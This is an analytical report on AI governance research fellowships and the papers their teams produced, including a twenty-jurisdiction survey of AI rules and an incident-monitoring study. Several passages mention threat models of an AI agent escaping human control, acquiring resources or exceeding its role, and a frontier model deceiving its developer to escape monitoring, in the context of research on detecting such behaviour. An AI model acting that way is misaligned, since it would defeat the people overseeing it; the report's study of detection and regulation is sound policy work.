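Someone who can't promise regular research hours may be better off with GovAI's Policy Program, which offers guided study, workshops and seminars. According to GovAI's announcement, the 2023 pilot lasted eight weeks and invited people recommended by organisations that develop talent for the field. Its subjects included AI standards, the control of AI hardware and international cooperation.

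The current version, the GovAI U.S. AI Policy Program, requires about five hours a week for twelve weeks, or about 60 hours in total. Each week, participants spend three hours reading or listening to podcasts and two in an evening session. The program is free, and participants can attend in Washington or by video with their cameras on. To list it on a CV, they must attend at least nine of the twelve sessions, write a short policy memo or opinion article, and pass an oral exam. They can therefore miss three weeks during a crisis at work without disrupting anyone else's project.

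This round is open only to US government staff and think tank researchers and affiliates, with a preference for people around Washington. It is a good option for a Senate staffer newly assigned to an AI bill. An engineer with a full-time job in Manchester would be ineligible but could apply to the Taskforce.

GovAI's main evidence of quality is the 90% recommendation rate in its survey after the 2025 round. Sixteen people finished the round, and if all of them had answered, the closest possible rates would be 87.5% (14 people) and about 94% (15 people). If only those who finished could answer, and GovAI rounded to the nearest whole number, then ten people answered and nine of them recommended it. The other six may have been just as pleased, or may have been too uninterested to reply.

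Even a full set of answers would show only that participants liked the programme. They might have enjoyed the guest speakers but learned little, or learned a lot that the reading list alone could have taught them. The survey would also probably miss people who left early, whose complaints would be the most useful. The oral exam is a better test of learning, especially if GovAI also examined people before they started.

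### When someone drops out

GovAI reports how many people finished the 2025 Policy Program but not how many began it, so its completion rate is unknown. BASE aimed for at least 80% completion in its first year and later named dropout as a key risk for its technical course. That target can illustrate how ordinary dropout would affect a team, although it isn't a measured completion rate.

If each associate on a team of four has an independent 80% chance of finishing, all four will finish on only 41% of teams. At least one person will leave on 59% of teams, and two or more will leave on 18% of all teams. With a 95% chance of finishing, about 19% of teams will lose someone. In practice departures probably cluster, because those who remain have more to do and less reason to think the paper will be good.

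A team project can survive the loss of one associate. Someone who leaves after six weeks has worked 48 hours, including 32 on meetings and reading under the assumptions above. The team loses the remaining 36 of her 52 research hours, or 17% of its total research hours, plus the time a colleague spends making sense of her notes. If a fellow with an individual project leaves at the same point, the programme probably loses the whole project, though nobody else has to rewrite a chapter.

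Team leaders at Arcadia Impact allocate the work, so if an associate left, the leader would presumably divide that person's part among the others or drop a question from the paper. Finding a replacement makes sense only in the first two or three weeks, because anyone joining later would spend much of the remaining time catching up on the reading.

Programmes can also make it easier for fellows to stay. FAS allowed absences for illness, holidays or work conflicts if fellows gave enough notice. BASE divides its technical course into small segments and provides regular office hours and teaching assistants for it. The Center for Humane Technology pays its stipend as fellows complete three milestones, which gives them a reason to finish. The Taskforce pays no stipend, so it has to rely on associates' interest in the work, loyalty to the team and the prospect of a published paper.

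## How research teams and mentorship are organised

Each Taskforce team has four associates and a Research Team Leader. It also has an expert partner, a senior practitioner in AI safety or governance who advises it from outside. Arcadia Impact's staff support all the teams in a cohort.

### Who decides what in a Taskforce team

When Arcadia Impact opened applications for summer 2026, it had already paired six projects with experts, so associates choose among topics but don't propose them. For example, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database was to advise on how companies should manage what they know about AI incidents under legal constraints, and José Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute on the choice between a weak treaty and none.

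According to Arcadia Impact's 2025 job advertisement, the leader then develops the research questions in consultation with the expert. The choice of questions can greatly change the project. For the summer brief on "red lines" in middle powers, Josephine Schwab and the expert, Caio Machado of The Future Society, designed a survey of twenty jurisdictions. The same brief could have led to a model law, a campaign plan or a close study of one parliament.

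Some projects continue the expert's own work. Aidan Homewood of GovAI advised the internal audit team, whose project built on earlier research by him and Jonas Freund, according to Ulster University. Machado and Schwab had also worked together before. They co-wrote an April 2026 paper on when AI incidents should trigger an international response with Francesca Gomez, who supports the Taskforce's teams, and others. A team that continues earlier work starts with a reading list and an adviser who knows the gaps in the research, but it is less likely to ask whether the original question was a good one.

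Once the questions are settled, the leader divides up the work, keeps it on schedule, edits the drafts and coaches the associates. Leaders also give feedback to the Taskforce Lead, Ben R Smith, on research direction, possible collaborations and how the programme could benefit associates' careers more.

The expert provides "research direction and oversight", according to the autumn call that Ogar reposted. Presumably this means agreeing the scope, suggesting people to interview and commenting on drafts. Arcadia Impact doesn't specify in its calls how many hours experts give or whether they can block a weak paper from publication. Experts may take part in a personal capacity, so their approval of a paper doesn't commit their employer.

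Arcadia Impact's staff sometimes help with research as well as administration. Richard and colleagues thank Smith and Gomez for feedback and project management support on the military command paper. Gomez also helped design the codebook for classifying legal provisions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues.

### What the contribution statements show

Many research papers include a statement of which author did what, often based on CRediT, a standard list of roles such as conceptualisation, investigation and drafting. Four Taskforce papers from 2026 have such statements. They are the jurisdictions survey, the military command paper, the crisis preparedness paper and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether open-source intelligence could reveal an AI system operating outside human control.

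No author is called the team leader in these statements, but the leader is fairly easy to identify from the authors' roles. Sarah Bollinger, Schwab and Ulysse Richard each handled project administration, and Isaak Mengesha conceived the crisis preparedness study.

| Paper | Drafting by the apparent leader | Drafting by associates | Expert partner | Reviewing and editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger and colleagues | Five of nine chapters | One chapter each | Thanked | Leader |
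| Schwab and colleagues | All ten sections | Eight subsections among three people | Author | Leader and expert |
| Richard and colleagues | All six sections | Between one and three parts each | Author | Leader and expert |
| *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* | The whole original draft | None | Thanked | All authors |

Fifteen associates worked on these papers, assuming everyone except the leaders and experts was an associate. None of them is credited with conceptualisation or methodology, partly because associates apply to Taskforce projects that already have a brief. They mostly gathered and analysed evidence. The crisis preparedness associates, for example, collected the sources, built a library of scenarios and assessed the capabilities government would need in each.

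Bollinger wrote five chapters and the associates wrote four, but the associates wrote more pages: about 38 to her roughly 26, going by the table of contents. Her chapters are the introduction, threat models, synthesis, recommendations and conclusion, so she controlled the argument, while the associates wrote most of the material that supports it.

It is harder to tell who wrote what in the survey and the military command paper, because the leader is credited with drafting every section, including those that associates also drafted. The credit would be the same whether an associate wrote a finished text that the leader polished or a page of notes that the leader turned into prose.

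The associates who worked on military command shared more of their sections. Sarah Cao worked on the illustrative scenarios, the section on the assumptions behind existing tests, and a later part on systems in which several AI agents work together. She must have seen more of the argument develop than someone with a single chapter. Di Cooke and Adrianna Tan both worked with Richard on how to tell whether a system's behaviour has changed since testing.

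Machado and Heather Frase, the expert on the military command project, are listed as authors on their teams' papers. Both are credited with conceptualisation, methodology, reviewing and supervision, but neither drafted any sections. Bollinger and colleagues only thank Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, in the open-source intelligence paper, although they write that his feedback shaped its framing, structure and recommendations. His contribution sounds very similar to Frase's and Machado's. Elizabeth Dearden-Williams and Jan Pieter Snoeij are also thanked rather than listed as authors in the crisis preparedness paper. Authorship is a poor measure of how much an expert helped, because experts might decline it if they disagree with a conclusion, have no time to check the text or need their employer's permission.

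On this evidence, the teams look more like a lead author with specialist contributors than a group of equals. This is sensible for associates with 96 hours each, and it probably makes the papers more consistent. But it gives associates less practice at deciding what a paper should be about, which is one of the harder parts of research.

The statements are limited evidence, however. They don't record what anyone learned, or a remark in a meeting that changed the leader's mind. Bollinger and colleagues used AI tools to help with drafting, as did the crisis preparedness team, so a drafting credit can cover quite different amounts of writing. The statements also come only from four teams that finished a paper, and a team that broke up before finishing would have left none.

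The statements are still useful to the associates, because the open-source intelligence and military command papers list them alphabetically, and an employer can't tell from the author list who did the most.

### How other programmes use mentors

In individual mentoring, each fellow meets regularly and privately with an expert. MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald* describes a stream in which Fitzgerald, a policy specialist at RAND, meets each fellow one-to-one for one to two hours a week. That amounts to 10 to 20 hours per fellow over ten weeks, not counting any time she spends reading drafts. Her theme is preparing policies that politicians could adopt soon after an AI incident. Fellows can study one scenario in depth, map many, or propose something else.

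Other mentors at MATS work differently. Two who share a stream on gradual disempowerment each meet a fellow for half an hour a week and expect a piece of work to comment on every week. The mentor of a stream on AI verification (checking whether AI developers comply with agreements) offers about an hour a week in total, which the whole team shares if it is a team project. Another mentor likes daily progress messages as well as a weekly meeting. A fellow's experience must therefore depend a good deal on the mentor.

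At IAPS, fellows have a mentor, a manager, and a coordinator who coaches them on their careers, project management and productivity. This lets the mentor concentrate on the substance of the research. Mentors also have the final say on whether to work with a fellow, which should reduce the number who lose interest halfway through. Most fellows join their mentor's existing work, so the mentor also gets some help.

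A GovAI supervisor usually gets less direct help, because fellows choose their own projects. A research manager helps each fellow decide which project and output would be most valuable. The supervisor then comments on the work, and the research manager makes sure the fellow sets clear goals and sticks to a timeline. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, each manager looks after around 15 fellows in a cohort of about 45 and meets each of them weekly. If each meeting lasts 45 minutes, that takes more than 11 hours a week.

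GovAI doesn't say in that advertisement how often fellows meet their supervisors. According to GovAI's *Visiting Position*, its year-long Research Scholars typically meet their supervisors weekly or every two weeks and also have a separate mentor. The three-month fellows may well meet their supervisors about as often.

The Future Impact Group (FIG) is closer to the Taskforce, since experienced project leads take on part-time associates. FIG's *AI Policy* lists its projects for spring 2025, and many of the leads wanted people who needed little supervision. Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum were among them, and wanted a blog post in the first month and a full paper by the end of week twelve. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, mostly offered written feedback about every two weeks. Rob Trager of the Oxford Martin School already had an outline and an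 early sample section for a research agenda on AI risk management, so an associate could start writing immediately but would have less say over the result.

*FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, FIG's listing for a later round, sets a minimum of eight hours a week, as the Taskforce does. *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, a listing from early 2026 with an AI-generated description, describes about ten hours a week of research on reports that Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would co-author. FIG expects most successful partnerships to continue past twelve weeks until the project is complete, so leads may have to commit for longer than the advertised term.

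| Programme | Who chooses the question | Contact with the expert | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | Leader and expert, within a set topic | Shared by the team, hours unstated | Paid team leader and programme staff |
| MATS, Fitzgerald's stream | Mentor sets a theme, fellow helps narrow it | 1 to 2 hours a week | Research management |
| IAPS | Usually follows the mentor's existing work | Weekly meeting | Manager and coordinator |
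| GovAI | Fellow, with a supervisor's input | Feedback on the work, frequency unstated | Weekly meeting with a research manager |
| FIG, Anderljung's independent projects | Fellow, guided by a list of ideas | Feedback about every two weeks | Troubleshooting and coworking sessions |

The Taskforce's structure saves experts' time. An expert who meets a whole team for an hour a week spends 12 hours on a cohort, whereas meeting the four associates separately for an hour a week each would take 48. The team's leader takes over much of the teaching and checking, and Arcadia Impact can hire more leaders far more easily than it can get more time from a senior official at the AI Security Institute.

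Experts' time is scarce partly because the programmes draw on the same people and organisations. Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford, is a featured IAPS mentor for 2026. He also appears to be the Mauricio who runs the verification stream at MATS, and is probably the "Mauricio B" who led a FIG project in 2025. GovAI staff have mentored for FIG and the Taskforce as well as for GovAI, and The Future Society has supplied experts to both IAPS and the Taskforce. A new fellowship therefore adds places for fellows but may not add mentors to the field.

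### What several disciplines add and cost

Mixing disciplines makes sense because a question about AI governance seldom falls within one profession. One FIG project asked what the regulation of algorithmic trading could teach people who want to govern AI agents. Its lead, Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that he was not an expert in finance, law or economics, so fellows needed a background in at least one of them. He would have struggled to notice a fellow's mistakes about financial markets, which may be why he offered introductions to specialists.

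Bollinger and colleagues call cross-functional teams "essential" for detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields that seldom work together, including cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. Someone who knows how cloud companies route traffic can spot signs that a specialist in government procurement would miss, and vice versa. Their conclusion is plausible, but it concerns teams that would monitor AI systems, and they didn't compare mixed teams with others, so it is weak evidence that a mixed team writes a better paper during a twelve-week fellowship.

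A team can also draw on outside experts. Schwab and colleagues thank twelve people by name, more than twice the number of authors, for helping to verify their findings on particular jurisdictions. A team of four or five could not have known the law of all twenty jurisdictions. Outside checkers take up little of the team's time and can catch a misread statute, but they come in too late to change the research question. A lawyer on the team from the first week might point out that it is studying the wrong statute.

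One drawback of mixing professions on a team is that they use the same words differently. Richard and colleagues explain in a footnote that "state" in their paper mainly means an AI system's changing memory, while in the crisis preparedness paper it means a government. In AI safety, "capability" usually means something a model can do, but the crisis preparedness team uses it for something a government can do, and distinguishes it from "capacity", the extent to which a particular government can do it. Such differences are easy to resolve once someone notices them, but until then two associates may agree on an outline that each understands differently.

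Coordination also takes more time as a team grows. Four associates and a leader form ten pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. If everything goes through the leader, only four of those pairs need to talk, which saves a lot of time for people who have only eight hours a week for the project. But the team then loses some of the benefit of having several disciplines. If an engineer's chapter relies on an assumption that a lawyer would reject, the leader has to notice the problem, because the lawyer may not read the chapter until the paper is nearly finished.

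Even a mixed team lacks some expertise. Richard and colleagues identify human supervision of AI agents as a problem for existing tests but don't assess how to solve it, partly because this would require methods from studies of human subjects, which were not part of the testing practice they reviewed. A specialist in human factors might have made that assessment feasible, although Richard and colleagues also explain that it depends on answering other questions first.

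### Where the structure can fail

The structure depends heavily on the leader, who may be the only person who knows how the parts of the project fit together. When an associate leaves, the team loses one part. If a leader runs two teams, as Arcadia Impact's advertisement allows, that leader's illness could delay the work of ten people, including both experts. Having an associate act as deputy would reduce this risk, as would keeping a shared record of why the team made its main decisions.

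A leader's mistakes also spread to the associates' work. The open-source intelligence paper is based on two threat models that Bollinger wrote, one about an AI agent that escapes and acquires resources, and the other about an agent that exceeds its intended role inside an institution. If these models omit an important kind of failure, the associates' chapters probably will too. The expert is the best check on this, because associates join after the topic is fixed and may hesitate to challenge the person who edits their work.

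Experts often have little time, however, and a twelve-week project can't wait for them. If an expert comments every two weeks and misses one round, the team goes four weeks without advice, a third of the programme. Advice is probably most valuable at the beginning, when the team can change the scope without losing work. The crisis preparedness team planned a matrix of 65 government capabilities and 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 combinations. If two raters each spent five minutes on every combination, they would need about 300 hours in total, out of the 384 that four associates supply. The team reports that a shortage of person-hours limited the pilot to 13 capabilities. A pilot was a reasonable response, but an experienced adviser can spot this kind of problem in the first week, when the team has more options than it would in week nine.

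Associates may also see little beyond their own chapter. Only the crisis preparedness paper's statement credits associates with reviewing and editing. Associates on the other teams may well have read and discussed full drafts without being credited. If they didn't, they missed a chance to learn how the whole argument worked, and the papers lost several informed readers.

Bollinger and colleagues write that their four workstreams "independently converge" on a gap between testing AI models in the laboratory and monitoring them in use. But the workstreams had the same leader, adviser and threat models, and they seem to have drawn on the same set of interviews. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between four separate studies would be.

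One remedy is for associates to exchange chapters before the leader writes the synthesis. If each spends three hours on a colleague's chapter, the team uses only 12 of its 384 hours. Each reader should come from a different profession than the writer and mark every claim she would not accept in her own field.

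## How one project went from brief to paper

Taskforce associates apply for a topic that Arcadia Impact has already agreed with an expert partner. In programmes such as GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows choose their own topics during the first two weeks. Full-time fellows have time for this because about 400 hours remain afterwards.

A Taskforce associate works only 16 hours in two weeks, barely enough to find out what others have written. If the four associates chose their own topic, they would then have to agree on a question. With a fixed topic, they can start on the evidence much sooner.

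GovAI's fellows can pick a question that suits their expertise or respond to a bill that appeared the week before. But a fellow may find out several weeks in that the question depends on data nobody will share. This risk should be lower because GovAI looks for applicants with good intuitions about which research is feasible.

GovAI also uses set projects. On its applied track, GovAI or a partner organisation, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, pitches the projects. This helps when someone needs work on a particular subject by a deadline. Past projects have included a series of memos on policy still being developed and an outreach strategy for an AI safety organisation.

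### From red lines to a survey of existing rules

Arcadia Impact advertised the project that led to the survey by Schwab and colleagues as "Opportunities for advancing red lines by country – middle powers legislation", with Caio Machado as the expert. The survey, dated August 2026, maps existing rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, and it includes all frontier models.

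The survey covers four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** whether anyone has to look for large-scale risks.
- **Evaluation and verification:** whether anyone has to test a model or check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** what the rules forbid, and who would notice a breach.
- **Serious incident reporting:** whether anyone has to notify an authority after serious harm.

Red lines are therefore only part of the paper, though they were the whole subject of the advertised project. The advertised title also suggests advice on what each country could do next. Schwab and colleagues instead describe what each country has already done, and they make policy suggestions for international coordination rather than for individual legislatures.

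They don't explain how the project changed, only why the survey was worth doing. Existing inventories, such as the OECD's, list a country's AI laws and strategies but often omit which duties these impose, on whom, or with what legal force.

The survey also draws on a paper that Machado, Schwab and others published in April, from which it takes the point that lawmakers must decide what counts as an incident before they can write a usable reporting rule. The paper covers much the same subject as a project with Machado that Arcadia Impact had offered in the winter cohort, on how severe an AI incident must be to count as an "unacceptable risk".

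### How the team built the dataset

The team began by defining an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks. They counted a company as a frontier developer if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Published estimates put both France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below this threshold.

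The team also wanted a spread of regions and considered which languages its members could read. The final list includes Japan, the UK, Kenya, Peru, the EU, and two EU members, France and Germany. Schwab and colleagues scored the countries on economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure and other measures to show that they cover a wide range. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the sample representative. The EU's binding AI law applies in both France and Germany, so the survey has fewer than twenty independent cases.

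Next, the team decided which documents to include. A law, guideline, strategy or bill could qualify if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it had a rule in one of the four areas that responded to risks specific to general-purpose AI. Rules about loss of control, or about AI that helps people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always counted as responding to such risks. The document also had to be current and, unless it was a national strategy, include an instruction to a particular actor. The team left out court rulings, most voluntary industry commitments, and defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules.

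The team included 101 documents. It excluded the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, because the convention covers AI in general and mentions neither loss of control nor these weapons. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had nevertheless negotiated or signed it. The exclusion is defensible, but it means the survey counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, not every rule that applies to it. For example, an ordinary data protection law can bind an AI developer without appearing in the dataset.

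The team then coded the documents using a codebook, which lists the information to record and the permitted answers. For each relevant section of a document, they usually made one record, copying the text word for word and noting who had to act, how binding the wording was, and which risks the text named. The codebook went through fourteen major versions as the team met difficult cases. These changes are understandable with a new subject, but they make consistency depend on how carefully the researchers rechecked their earlier records. Schwab and colleagues don't report how often two people coding the same section agreed.

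Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, helped with 471 of the 587 records by finding relevant sections and suggesting codes. A researcher then checked every suggestion against the original text. Five researchers working eight hours a week from 8 June to 30 July would have had about 300 hours, or half an hour per record, including the time to find and read the documents. They probably could not have finished without this help. However, people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have reached themselves, and checking the suggested sections doesn't reveal relevant sections that the model missed.

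When the team found no rule in one of the four areas, it recorded a "confirmed absence" only if a researcher had searched all the planned sources with the same set of terms and an outside expert had seen the report on that jurisdiction without pointing out a missing document. If the search was incomplete, the researcher had to mark the area as uncertain. This is one of the method's best features because it distinguishes a country with no reporting rule from one that nobody has checked.

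The total of 205 confirmed absences is confusing, though, because twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, or 92 with the three subnational units the team also mapped. Some combinations must therefore have several records, perhaps one for each document. The paper's table of coverage by jurisdiction shows the gaps better than this total.

Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and sent reports to experts on the other seventeen. Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but the Japanese interviewee explained that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An expert on the United Arab Emirates said that a bank could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance, even though it has no statutory force. The coding makes both countries' rules look weaker than they probably are,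 and with only three sets of interviews the team can't tell how often this happens.

### One Korean provision in the codebook

In January 2026, South Korea's Financial Services Commission issued AI guidelines for the financial sector. One provision, on AI incidents that could grow into a systemic risk, shows how the coding worked. The full record isn't public, but the paper's codebook and its discussion of the provision give most of the entries.

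| Information in the codebook | Entry for the Korean provision |
|---|---|
| Type of document | Soft law (here, voluntary guidelines) |
| Scope | One sector, financial services |
| Governance area | Serious incident reporting |
| Who must act | Financial companies |
| Who receives the report | The supervisory authority |
| Trigger | An AI incident that risks becoming systemic has occurred or may occur |
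| Time allowed | "Immediately", with no fixed period |
| Consequence of not reporting | Not specified |
| Reporting channel | Existing system for financial incidents |

Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty enforceable only if it names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The Korean provision lacks a deadline and a consequence. It also applies to financial companies rather than to the companies that build AI models, and a financial company may know very little about why a model failed.

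Nobody on the team could read Korean well enough to work from the original documents, so the researchers used AI translation. As a check, they had Claude Opus and a model from Mistral translate the text back, and they referred important differences to people for review. Back-translation can catch a lost "not", but it is less likely to reveal that a Korean legal term is narrower than its English equivalent.

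The survey counts South Korea as covering incident reporting only because of this voluntary provision. A binding law backed by fines would count the same, so the number of areas a country covers is a poor measure of how strong its rules are.

### What the survey found

According to Schwab and colleagues, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. Half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, while the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85.

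The 22% depends on how the team counted. One duty spread over five sections produces five records, while the same duty in a single section usually produces one. The total of 382 also includes provisions in bills that had not passed in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Neither problem affects the finding that half the jurisdictions have no binding provision, so that finding is probably more useful.

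Even where binding rules exist, they can apply to different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can dispute this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. A model between the two thresholds would normally have extra duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

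Evaluation is common but rarely compulsory. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law, and 90 allow organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. However, the section on evaluation lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to the model's developer, so South Korea may be the one exception. The Korean law is worth checking before citing the claim.

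The results on prohibitions come closest to answering the advertised question. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. The difference matters because a developer can test for a dangerous capability before release, while an authority can usually act against a forbidden use only after someone has broken the rule. Only one prohibition concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way to detect a breach. Countries negotiating an international agreement on the most dangerous capabilities would therefore find few national laws to copy.

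Individual countries could take two steps without an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. A government could add a missing part to a rule it already has, such as a way to detect breaches of a ban. Dubai's international financial centre did something similar in 2026, when it created a certification scheme to support prohibitions from 2023. Governments could also give their evaluation bodies the power to act on test results.

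The findings also partly support Anton Leicht, the critic of regulation by middle powers, who thinks these countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Most of the rules already apply to those who use, buy or distribute AI systems, and Schwab and colleagues write that these jurisdictions have in effect made the change he recommends. The survey doesn't measure the effects of any rule, so it can't show whether this was a good choice.

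Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what the documents require, not whether companies report incidents or authorities respond. They built their framework partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's rules come out as the most complete. Their definition of a serious incident also leaves out rules that cover only near misses, although a good safety regime might well have such rules. They expect the findings to be out of date within months.

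The team also checked whether its inclusion test had distorted the results. Twelve documents had qualified only because they defined a type of general-purpose AI, such as generative AI, and didn't describe what makes a model general. The main pattern remained when the team removed these documents, which supplied 12% of the provisions. This suggests the inclusion test didn't distort the main pattern, but it can't show how the results would change with different jurisdictions or a different definition of a serious incident.

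### The timetable and the unfinished work

Arcadia Impact set the cohort's dates, and the other dates come from the paper.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May | Applications for the cohort close |
| 1 June | Cohort begins |
| 8 June | Team begins collecting and coding documents |
| 30 July | Coding ends and the team fixes the dataset |
| 21 August | Cohort ends |
| August | Date on the draft paper |

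Coding began only a week after the cohort started, when fellows on GovAI's research track would still have been exploring topics. It took up almost two-thirds of the programme. After the team fixed the dataset, just over three weeks remained, or about 25 hours for an associate working eight hours a week. Some writing may have started earlier, but the authors were still consulting sources on 15 August.

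The schedule was feasible because the team could divide the work by country. Each researcher could cover a few jurisdictions without waiting for the others, and the shared codebook made the results comparable. The team could also include very recent documents, such as an AI risk framework that Taiwan published on 7 July. The summer project on whether a weak treaty is better than none would have been harder to divide, because changing one part of such an argument can affect all the others.

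However, dividing the work by country delays the comparison until most of the records are ready, and the paper shows signs of haste. The number of jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas is sixteen in the abstract but fifteen in the conclusion. Taiwan may account for the difference, because it has provisions on evaluation in the coverage table but is listed in the text among the jurisdictions with none. A few more weeks of checking would probably have resolved this and the contradictory statements about South Korea.

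Schwab and colleagues call the paper a draft and invite comments. They leave several larger questions to later work, including whether authorities receive the reports the rules require and whether one company could comply with different countries' duties at once. They also suggest repeating the survey in a year. This work would take longer than one cohort lasts, and studying what happens in practice would require many more interviews.

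The team has published its lists of 101 documents, 144 institutions and 52 definitions, so outsiders can check whether it missed an important law. It has not published the 587 provision records because it is still reviewing some of the coding and may add more jurisdictions. Other researchers can ask for them, on terms to be agreed. Without the records, they can't recalculate the 22% or see how the team coded South Korea's Article 30.

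## What the teams have published and who has used it

Arcadia Impact advertised five projects for the Taskforce's winter 2026 cohort and six for the summer. At least six of the eleven have produced public papers, including the survey by Schwab and colleagues. Two of the papers date from April 2026. In one, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how to tell whether a kind of AI incident is really becoming more common. The other is the paper on international responses to AI incidents that Machado and Schwab wrote with Francesca Gomez and others.

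| Cohort | Advertised project | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | How AI incidents emerge in phases | Abraham and colleagues, April |
| Winter | Severity threshold for AI incidents | Paper on international incident response, April |
| Winter | Open-source intelligence on loss of control | Bollinger and colleagues, June |
| Winter | Stress-testing a loss of control safety case | None known |
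| Winter | Red lines through the network of AI safety institutes | None known |
| Summer | Risk scenarios for government | *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, August |
| Summer | Red lines in middle powers | Schwab and colleagues, August |
| Summer | Testing AI agents in military command | Richard and colleagues, August |
| Summer | How companies manage knowledge of incidents | None known |
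| Summer | Weak treaty or no treaty | None known |
| Summer | Building shared understanding through safety reviews | None known |

The two April papers are only probable matches. Each covers its project's subject and lists as an author the expert named in Arcadia Impact's advertisement for that project.

"None known" is weak evidence that a project failed. The team may have written a private brief, fallen behind or given up, or its paper may be public but hard to find under the Taskforce's name. Bollinger and colleagues dated their paper 23 June, about two months after the winter cohort ended in late April. A summer team working at that pace would publish in late October. The two missing winter papers are late by that standard, though a team that studied a company's confidential safety case might be unable to publish.

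A count like this also favours projects that suit public papers. Arcadia Impact promised "papers, briefs" from the summer teams, and a brief for one ministry could fulfil that promise without being published. GovAI's fellows may write a report, an article or a blog post, while MATS also suggests memos and comments on proposed regulations. Regulatory comments are usually public, but a memo to a minister's adviser may be more useful and stay private. Comparing programmes by their publications would therefore partly measure which formats they prefer.

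### Learning from AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm involving AI, mostly from the press. If its reports of some problem double, the technology may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be more interested. Health officials have the same difficulty with disease counts, so they often judge which phase an outbreak is in. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents. A type of incident starts with no known cases, then occurs rarely, and may then spread rapidly. It may settle at a high level with no effective countermeasures, come partly under control, and finally become rare again.

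They tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles they drive each year. The team sorted each month into a phase twice, once using the database and once using the official collision reports. The results matched in 13 of 85 months, when chance alone would have produced about eight matches. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for chance:

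κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some disagreement was unavoidable, since the database had no incidents in 46 of the months while California had collisions in all of them. But the phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months.

This negative result is useful because it gives officials a reason not to judge risk from press reports. Another of the team's findings is much weaker. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per mile driven seemed to fall, which the team takes as a sign that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than worse safety. But the p-value for the fall was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant.

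Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the data as one input. As an example, they used press reports and their knowledge of the industry to identify Waymo's arrival in California in 2016 and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. Their account is reasonable, but they already knew the history and had the collision reports. A fair test would ask an outside panel that didn't know the history and hadn't seen the reports. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning can be used to detect changes in how many cars are on the road, but not in how dangerous each car is.

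Their second case, deepfakes, has no official count to compare with. The team analysed 296 incidents and estimated the availability of deepfake software from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular tools. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, and the result held under many changes to the model's settings. But programmers' bookmarks are a poor guide to how many fraudsters use a tool, and changing the settings can't fix that. Under the six-phase rules, the problem counted as partly under control, but the team overrode this label because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. That may be good judgement, but another panel could have kept the label.

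*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the data are so poor. SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, supported the paper, which is a good comparison because it covers much the same subject. It reviews how regulators, researchers and databases define, classify, monitor, report and analyse incidents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, counts an incident as serious only if it leads to actual harm. California's law also covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. The same event could therefore require a report in California but not in the EU.

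Sidhu and colleagues also list open questions, such as whether a failure that recurs in a thousand deployments is one incident or a thousand. They propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. A regulator could adopt the template much more easily than Abraham and colleagues' statistical method, but the template would help only if companies had to fill it in.

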